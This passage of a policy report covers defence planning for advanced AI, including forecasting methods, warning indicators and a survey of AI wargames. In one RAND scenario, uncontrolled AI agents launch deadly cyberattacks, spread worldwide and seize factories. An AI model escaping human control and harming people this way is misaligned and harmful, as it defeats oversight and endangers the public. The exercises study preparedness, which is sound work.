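If one state leads in a fast future, for example, the best plan is to go all-in, which scores 80. Hedging scores 55, so its regret is 80 − 55 = 25. That is the highest regret hedging could bring in any of the futures, compared with 50 for going all-in and 80 for buying only present platforms. A ministry that wants to minimise its worst regret should therefore hedge.

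That rule takes no account of how likely each future is. To include this, let p be the combined probability of the two fast futures, and assume that they are equally likely. Each then has a probability of p/2, and the slow future has a probability of 1 − p. The expected values are:

Present platforms only: 100(1 − p) + 30(p/2) + 0(p/2) = 100 − 85p

All-in on advanced AI: 50(1 − p) + 90(p/2) + 80(p/2) = 50 + 35p

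Platforms plus hedges: 90(1 − p) + 70(p/2) + 55(p/2) = 90 − 27.5p

Hedging has a higher expected value than present platforms when 90 − 27.5p > 100 − 85p, which means p is above 10/57.5, or about 17%. It has a higher expected value than going all-in when 90 − 27.5p > 50 + 35p, which means p is below 40/62.5, or 64%. If p is 40%, hedging has an expected value of 79, compared with 66 for present platforms and 64 for going all-in.

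With these scores, an official who puts the chance of a fast future at 20% and another who puts it at 60% should both hedge. Their disagreement about when general AI will arrive need not change this year's budget. Which fast future is more likely also makes little difference. If one state were certain to lead in any fast future, hedging would be best when the chance of a fast future was between about 15% and 62%. If several states were certain to share the technology, the range would be 20% to about 67%.

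The result depends much more on how well the hedges work. If they are nearly useless, hedging might score only 40 in the fast shared future and 10 in the one with a single leader. Its maximum regret would then rise to 70, and going all-in now would become the option with the smallest maximum regret. There would also no longer be any probability at which hedging has the highest expected value. The ministry might therefore learn more from testing its hedges than from refining its forecast.

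In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommended something close to hedging for the United States. They wanted the country to give priority to avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than concentrate on winning the race to general AI or on slowing the technology down. Whether this is good advice depends on which measures would prevent a disaster, much as the imaginary ministry's choice depends on its hedges.

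### Asking experts and keeping score

The ministry needs at least a rough value for p. RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to combine the views of experts without letting the most senior or talkative person dominate. Each expert answers separately, sees a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revises. The officers in Dewar's sleep exercise took part in a version of this method.

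In an early experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 at first and from 167 to 360 by the end. No such attack took place, so nobody knows whether the final estimates were right.

Forecasting tournaments add a check on accuracy. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence, had five university-led teams compete to forecast world events, such as whether a leader would lose power by a certain date. Jason Matheny, who later sponsored Allen and Chan's study, was the tournament's first manager. IARPA scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score, which in its simplest form is:

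score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Forecasters get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by claiming to be certain the event will happen.

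The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team. The team recruited thousands of volunteers, gave them short lessons in probability, and put the best forecasters together in groups. When averaging the forecasts, it gave more weight to recent ones and to people with good records. It also moved the average away from 50%, because each person usually had only part of the evidence. One way to do this is to replace an average p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into about 84%. After two years the team was so far ahead that IARPA dropped the other teams.

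Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warned that people who do well on precise, short-term questions may do badly on vague ones about the distant future, and nobody can yet score a forecast of when general AI will arrive. AI researchers may be poor forecasters, and good forecasters may know little about AI. The review cited an analysis of 95 earlier predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were much like non-experts'.

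Officials may also ignore good forecasts. American intelligence agencies ran a classified prediction market for about ten years and closed it in 2020. According to the RAND review, one reason officials ignore forecasts is that they rarely show what a decision would change. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether a particular action would lower it to 10%.

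The review proposed asking conditional questions. The imaginary ministry could ask how likely its fleet would be to survive a cyberattack run by advanced AI in 2035 if it installs the hedges and if it does not. The answers would improve the scores in its table, where an error could do the most harm. The ministry could also ask questions whose answers it could check within a year or two, such as whether AI will break into a copy of a warship's computer system by the end of 2027.

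### From an assumption to an indicator

During the Cold War, Western intelligence agencies kept lists of things the Soviet Union would probably have to do before attacking, such as moving fuel forward and calling up reservists. Analysts constantly checked for these signs, but people can see such signs and still explain them away. In October 1973, Israeli intelligence officers watched Egyptian forces gather at the Suez Canal and concluded that an attack was unlikely, because they believed Egypt would not go to war without better aircraft and missiles.

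Signs are harder to dismiss if officials agree beforehand what they will do about them. The imaginary ministry could start with its assumption that warships' computers will be secure enough for the ships to fight:

- Every three months, engineers give the best AI they can get a copy of a warship's computer system and measure how long it takes to find a way to disable the ship. They also measure how long the navy takes to repair such a flaw across the fleet.
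- The AI crosses the threshold if it succeeds within 30 days in two tests in a row, while repairs take more than 90 days.
- Within 60 days of that result, the head of the navy must disconnect weapons from outside networks where possible, and move 3% of the next year's shipbuilding money into faster repairs and manual controls.

Dewar and colleagues suggested that, before deciding to wait for such a signal, planners ask whether there will be a warning and, if so, whether it will leave enough time to act. The ministry can wait to disconnect a network, which might take weeks. But fitting manual controls to a whole fleet might take five years, so it should probably start that now and treat the threshold only as a reason to speed up the work. AI now finds software flaws much faster than people repair them, so a ministry that ran this test today might learn from the first result that AI had already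 crossed the threshold.

No indicator is perfectly reliable. Suppose the ministry thinks a fast future has a 10% chance, and the AI would cross the threshold in 80% of fast futures and 20% of slow ones. Of 1,000 cases, 100 would be fast, and the AI would cross the threshold in 80 of them. The other 900 would be slow, and it would cross in 180 of them. Only 80 of the 260 crossings, or about 31%, would therefore occur in fast futures.

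Even so, the alarm would change the decision. It would raise the chance of a fast future from 10%, where the invented scores above favour present platforms, to 31%, where they favour hedging. If a second indicator of the same quality also sounded the alarm, the chance would rise to 64%, where going all-in is as good as hedging. But the two indicators would have to be independent, and tests of hacking and programming, for instance, measure much the same skill.

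It is therefore better to use several kinds of indicator. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that officials, members of Congress and outside experts at a meeting in January broadly agreed that the dangers of advanced AI do not depend on a single milestone. They expected the risks to emerge as AI reasons better, works more independently and contributes more to research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposed watching five areas: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing, and abilities with direct security uses.

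The review also gave two example triggers for governments to revise plans that assume general AI is far away: if AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second trigger is hard to measure. OpenAI's figure of 46%, for instance, covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, not all of its research.

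However, the review advised against letting indicators trigger automatic responses. AI had already passed professional examinations and many other tests without causing any dramatic change in policy, and people had disagreed about what each result meant. This history can also support automatic responses, since governments had rarely decided in advance what they would do. A sensible compromise is to automate small, reversible actions, such as the 3% transfer, and to require a review with a deadline when an indicator reaches the threshold for a large change.

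### Someone has to use the answer

All these methods organise people's judgement about futures someone has already imagined. Forecasters answer the questions they receive, and an intelligence officer watches for the signs on her list. The imaginary ministry's table has three futures and three plans, but the best plan may be one nobody proposed. Planners can reduce these omissions by inviting outsiders, as RAND did when it looked for threats to the Army's assumptions, but they can't eliminate them.

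The work also needs a decision-maker who wants it, and net assessment nearly ended for lack of one. In August 1972 Marshall's small group on the National Security Council staff proposed its first studies. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, objected to having several departments do them together without a well-understood method. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, agreed in October to a more cautious start but wanted to wait until after the election. By March 1973 there was still no programme, and Marshall suggested giving up if work could not begin within a couple of months.

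In *Program for National Net Assessment* (29 March 1973), Kissinger ordered an interdepartmental group to write a paper defining net assessment. Marshall had told him three weeks earlier that such a group would probably produce little of value and was really a "ploy" to involve the main departments. The group did lead to Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, under which the departments named representatives to a standing committee. In October Marshall moved the work to the Pentagon, where the new secretary of defence, James Schlesinger, an old colleague from RAND, wanted the assessments.

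## What have wargames about advanced AI shown?

In a wargame, the players make the decisions that a planner writing a scenario would make for everyone, and some of them may want the plan to fail. Researchers have now run hundreds of games and tabletop exercises about very capable AI, often with serving officials among the players.

### How a game works

Designers start with a question and choose roles that suit it, such as a cabinet or two rival governments. They write an opening scenario and brief the players, who discuss it and choose their moves. The next step, called adjudication, is deciding what the moves achieve. A facilitator may use her own judgement, apply fixed rules, roll dice or rely on a separate group of referees. In the debrief at the end, the players discuss why they acted as they did and what they wished they had known.

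*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) noted that the simplest games take an hour or two, while the largest last several days and can take more than a year to plan. It also summarised wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels's classification of policy games. Some games explore how experts think a problem works, and others compare decisions under different conditions, look for new options, or judge players against a standard.

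Wargames are useful for exposing gaps in planning. If experienced officials spend half an hour arguing about who can order a company to switch off a data centre, the government probably needs to settle that question. Players may also think of an option that the designers missed. But if three groups out of ten start a war, this does not mean that a real crisis would have a 30% chance of leading to war, because the designers chose the crisis, the players knew that nobody would die, and a real cabinet might contain very different people.

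### A cyberattack with no known attacker

RAND runs a series of two-hour exercises called Infinite Potential. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. An expert briefs them, a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and they recommend what the president should do. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse. Notetakers record what the players' arguments depend on and which capabilities and plans the players lack.

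RAND writes both turns in advance and uses no opposing team, so the exercises are better at testing how officials understand a crisis than at testing whether their strategy would work.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) described four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from the spring of 2025. The 50 players included 17 current or former officials. One group consisted entirely of such officials, while another, with 12 players, had one official and nine junior analysts.

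The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players favored very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
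| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| AI that nobody controls | Lock down networks quickly, before it spreads | Partner needed at once |

A week later in the scenario, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals. All four groups wanted to fight back but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area.

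They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but did not know which these were or how to work with the many companies, some foreign, that make and run them. One group realised that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to organise a response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

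Players wanted a way to identify an attacker quickly, backup systems for essential services, a response plan written beforehand and a private channel to Beijing for such emergencies. They also thought some measures were worth taking regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military networks and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The conflict over China is the most valuable result. A president cannot easily mobilise against China and ask for its help in the same week, so officials have a reason to invest in identifying attackers, however likely a rogue AI may be.

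RAND's other scenarios produced similar results. In Two Moonshots, China starts a $200 billion programme to build general AI within 12 months, then an American company claims to have built it and asks for government support. Another *Infinite Potential* report, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), found over six runs that players' advice depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on how they defined general AI. The Pentagon's steering committee could face the same problem, because Congress told it to study general AI but did not define the term.

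The Viral Uplift scenario has the largest published set of runs. In their *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises in which 119 people in total responded to a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

### Racing to build it

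In Intelligence Rising, teams compete to develop advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and two other facilitators ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with eight to 12 players. Two teams play governments, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among the technologies on a chart. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret. The facilitator decides the results using dice and scores for each team's money and its diplomatic, military and cyber power. The most advanced AI on the chart would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

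When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each team rolls separately, and a single failure ruins the ending. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80% with one system but 0.8³, or about 51%, with three.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported several patterns:

- Teams very often stole one another's AI models or research secrets, and players who had neglected security could lose their lead near the end.
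- In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.
- Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some were still working on misinformation when companies were close to building the most advanced AI.
- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and at least one party usually broke it.
- No team that was ready to deploy the most advanced AI delayed over safety, although facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

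Some of these patterns come partly from the game's rules. The designers wrote that they had built the game so that companies would outpace governments unless governments acted early, so the fact that government teams fell behind is weak evidence about real governments.

The refusal to delay is more informative because the players were free to choose. At least 39 of the 43 games included people with expert knowledge of AI, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes the dangers of AI very seriously. If even these players would not wait, competitive pressure may be hard to resist. But they wanted to win, and their choices had no consequences after the game ended.

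The facilitators also observed that teams playing China tended to be careful about AI safety, and more consistent than those playing the United States. But most of the games took place in Britain, the United States and continental Europe, and many players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, so the result mainly indicates how educated Westerners imagine China's government.

A facilitator's judgement can also strongly affect how a game turns out. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* described a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator told them that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. That view is reasonable, but a moderator who understood Beijing differently could have told them the opposite, which would have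 changed the rest of the game.

### What governments have played

The clearest case of a government helping to run an exercise on advanced AI is a set of sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The British government's AI Security Institute organised them with RAND's European branch and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

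In the scenario, criminals use a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake. Officials have no independent way to judge how dangerous the model is and must rely on the company's account. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run. After that, any influence ministers have over FlowGPT's developer is of little use.

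The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds beforehand. They also wanted their own experts to assess AI models, much as the American players in Robot Insurgency did. This similarity is encouraging because the players and scenarios differed, though RAND helped design both sets of exercises.

The US Army's tabletop exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 had a much more immediate aim. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI spent half a day on an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an enemy used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could respond.

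The Army asked the executives which existing products could help. Brandon Pugh, its principal cyber adviser, said they were not there "to develop new requirements from scratch". The Army hoped to try promising tools within 30 to 90 days. But the general in charge of its cyber command also left with 19 points for improvement, none of which was a specific product. At an earlier exercise, in September 2025, about 15 chief executives helped launch a project that included using AI to automate the Pentagon's budgeting process.

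The exercise was a sensible use of half a day, since AI already finds flaws faster than people can repair them. But the Army had settled the most interesting questions beforehand by assuming that the enemy would attack the Army's current networks and that better software was the answer. Nobody had to consider whether the Army should depend on such networks.

Members of two House committees played a similar near-term game, run by the Washington research organisation CSIS, on 21 July 2026. According to CSIS's account, *Red Kraken*, the lawmakers defended American transport during a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. Each side placed tokens on ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

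The AI first concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days, and later moved to software that the lawmakers had left undefended. The rules made this likely. If each side had 30 tokens and the defenders put three on every target, an attacker who moved after them could put six on each of five targets and win all five. CSIS concluded that the game demonstrated how well a trained agent could imitate Beijing. But an agent trained on past Chinese operations will naturally produce attacks that resemble them, and this does not show whether it can anticipate a new kind of attack.

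The armed forces are also interested in using AI in wargames, both as an opponent and as a tool. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes plans for Marines and others to fight an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and aircraft carriers. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) quotes a senior Air Force official as saying in November that AI would transform wargames in the coming years. Better simulations of today's forces may be very useful, but people can build them without asking what forces a country with general AI would want.

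| Exercise | Players | Time covered | AI in the scenario | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Officials and analysts | One week, 12 to 18 months ahead | Agents that nobody controls | Find missing capabilities and plans |
| Intelligence Rising | Mainly people working in AI or training to | Several two-year turns | As transformative as farming or the steam engine | Teach players and explore possible futures |
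| European exercises | Senior officials | A single crisis | Advanced models that criminals misuse | Prepare governments for a crisis |
| US Army | Technology executives with Army leaders | A single crisis | Continuous, adaptive cyberattacks | Find existing tools for cyber defence |
| Red Kraken | Members of Congress | Summer 2027 | AI-directed cyberattacks | Improve cyber defences and policy |

The publicly known official games still deal with present missions or crises that could happen soon. Even RAND's exercises on general AI are near-term by Allen and Chan's definition. RAND's researchers chose a date 12 to 18 months away because AI is improving so quickly, and they thought American policy on general AI would probably develop through crises. Participants in the Canadian government's 2025 workshop considered superintelligence by 2030, but they discussed fixed scenarios instead of playing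 against one another. Classified games may be set further in the future.

### How much the results can prove

People who accept an invitation to a game about AI are not typical officials. RAND invited officials from agencies whose work involved AI or might be affected by it, and others who had shown an interest in the subject. Donors who have long worried about advanced AI, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, partly funded RAND's exercises, though RAND says donors don't influence its findings. Most Intelligence Rising players came to the game through word of mouth.

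RAND's main response is to repeat the exercises with different people. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. More runs make it less likely that one forceful player or an unusual group explains a result, but they don't correct a mistake in a scenario, because every group that plays it starts with the same mistake.

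RAND could learn more from Robot Insurgency by varying the scenario. Smith and colleagues planned to give some later players a way to identify the attacker quickly, to see how much it helped. Suppose RAND ran 20 exercises and gave players this ability in half of them. Suppose also that eight of the ten groups with the ability chose to work with China, compared with three of the ten without it. A gap at least that large would still appear about 7% of the time if the ability made no difference. The 20 exercises would need roughly 260 players and leave some doubt, but they would provide much better evidence than four runs of a single version.

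AI players could let researchers repeat a wargame thousands of times with little effort, but the results would mostly be evidence about how language models behave. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players represent two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and admitted that they did not know where the escalation came from.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that running Intelligence Rising had made them significantly more worried about a military conflict over AI. They had designed the rules and judged the moves, so their increased worry may partly reflect their own assumptions.

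They were unusually open about this problem. They published the main rules, acknowledged that the facilitators were also the designers and authors, and noted that they had compared notes and written up only 17 of the 43 games at the time. They also urged other teams to build their own games. The result would be much more convincing if a team with different assumptions also found that the side in second place attacked the leader.

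The game's designers made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, so that players would take rapid change seriously, and the faster pace turned out to be closer to reality. But the game had no role for start-ups, which went on to build many of the best products.

### The games that Allen and Chan wanted

Allen and Chan recommended that the Pentagon look for disruptive military innovations, which would require what Bartels classed as games for finding new options. None of the exercises in the table was mainly of that kind. RAND's players usefully worked out what a government would lack in a crisis, but RAND told them to assume that technology and world politics had otherwise changed little, which left no room to invent a new kind of armed force.

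The Naval War College's carrier games of the 1920s are still the best model. The players learned that a fleet gained a large advantage by launching many aircraft at once. Joseph Reeves, who had taught tactics at the college, then took command of the Navy's aircraft in the Pacific and showed in trials at sea that the idea worked. Within a few years, he raised the number of aircraft operating from the experimental carrier *Langley* from about 14 to about 40.

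A comparable game about AI might give two teams the same advanced AI, a fixed budget and ten years to build their forces, and then have them fight. One team might buy no large ships, or spend most of its money on breaking the other's networks before the war. The Pentagon could test the most promising ideas with real equipment. This would take far longer than a two-hour exercise, and there is no public sign that the Pentagon has run such a game.

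The sponsor would also have to accept an unwelcome result. In a $250 million Pentagon exercise in 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general playing the enemy, used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American ships in the opening attack. The organisers put the ships back into the game and limited what he could do. They had a practical reason to continue, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part, but Van Riper had found the kind of disruptive tactic that Allen and Chan later wanted games to reveal.
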